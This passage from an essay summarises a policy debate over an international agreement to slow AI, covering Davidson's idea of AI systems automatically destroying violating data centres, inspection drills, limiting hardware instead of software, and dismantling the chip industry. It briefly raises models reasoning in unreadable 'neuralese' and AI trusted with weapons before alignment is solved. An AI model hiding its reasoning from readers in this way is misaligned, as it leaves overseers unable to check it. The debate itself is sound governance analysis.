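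Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically if they detected a violation, so that a government could not lose its nerve. But the government would have to trust AIs with weapons while alignment was still unsolved, and a false alarm would be disastrous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be almost 10 per cent.

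Drills could settle the technical doubts. Inspectors could start a forbidden training run without warning and measure how long the other country took to notice. They could also test the shutdown devices at a few real data centres. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* considers government conduct the plan's weakest part, and no drill could show what a president would do in response to a real violation. The closest evidence would be whether governments enforced smaller penalties that also hurt their own companies.

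### Limiting hardware first

Davidson tentatively prefers to reverse the plan, so that governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. A collapse of the agreement would then be less dangerous, because there would be far fewer chips to misuse.

Davidson accepts that this has serious drawbacks. With fewer chips, companies would be more tempted to let their models reason in neuralese instead of readable text. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects would gain more from every advance. He thinks better security would help, and so would favouring methods that work only on very large systems or special hardware.

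His strongest argument is that governments could reverse a limit on hardware. If they limited hardware and found the new designs unsafe, they could build more data centres. If they built the data centres first and then found that the threat to destroy them wasn't credible, they would have to persuade companies to dismantle some of the most valuable property in the world.

A reader of Forethought's article thinks this would be meaningfully worse than Plan A, because progress in software is less predictable and a single invention could suddenly make AI much more capable. Governments would also have to judge which research was safe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model seem slightly smarter. By the time American regulators raise it with India, companies in Europe and the United States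 have copied the method, and the president is busy with a war. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than half, but would trust them to control chips and factories, which are physical.

That is an argument for limiting hardware, but it also applies to Davidson's proposal, which needs regulators to keep software progress slow. The limit on chips would partly do this, since researchers need chips for their experiments. A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on *AI 2040*, thinks heavily restricting the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years without directly trying to stop progress in algorithms.

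The AI Futures Project still prefers its own approach, provided that the countries can reverse the growth in computing power if the deal fails. This answers Davidson's objection only if the countries would really carry out the threat to reverse that growth.

Governments could also dismantle the chip industry entirely by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines in those factories. The commenter who proposed this estimates that companies would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train frontier models again, so there would be time to negotiate another agreement if the first failed. Someone on the project's side replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that without large data centres elsewhere, a secret project with 100,000 chips might go from insignificant to the most powerful AI project on Earth.
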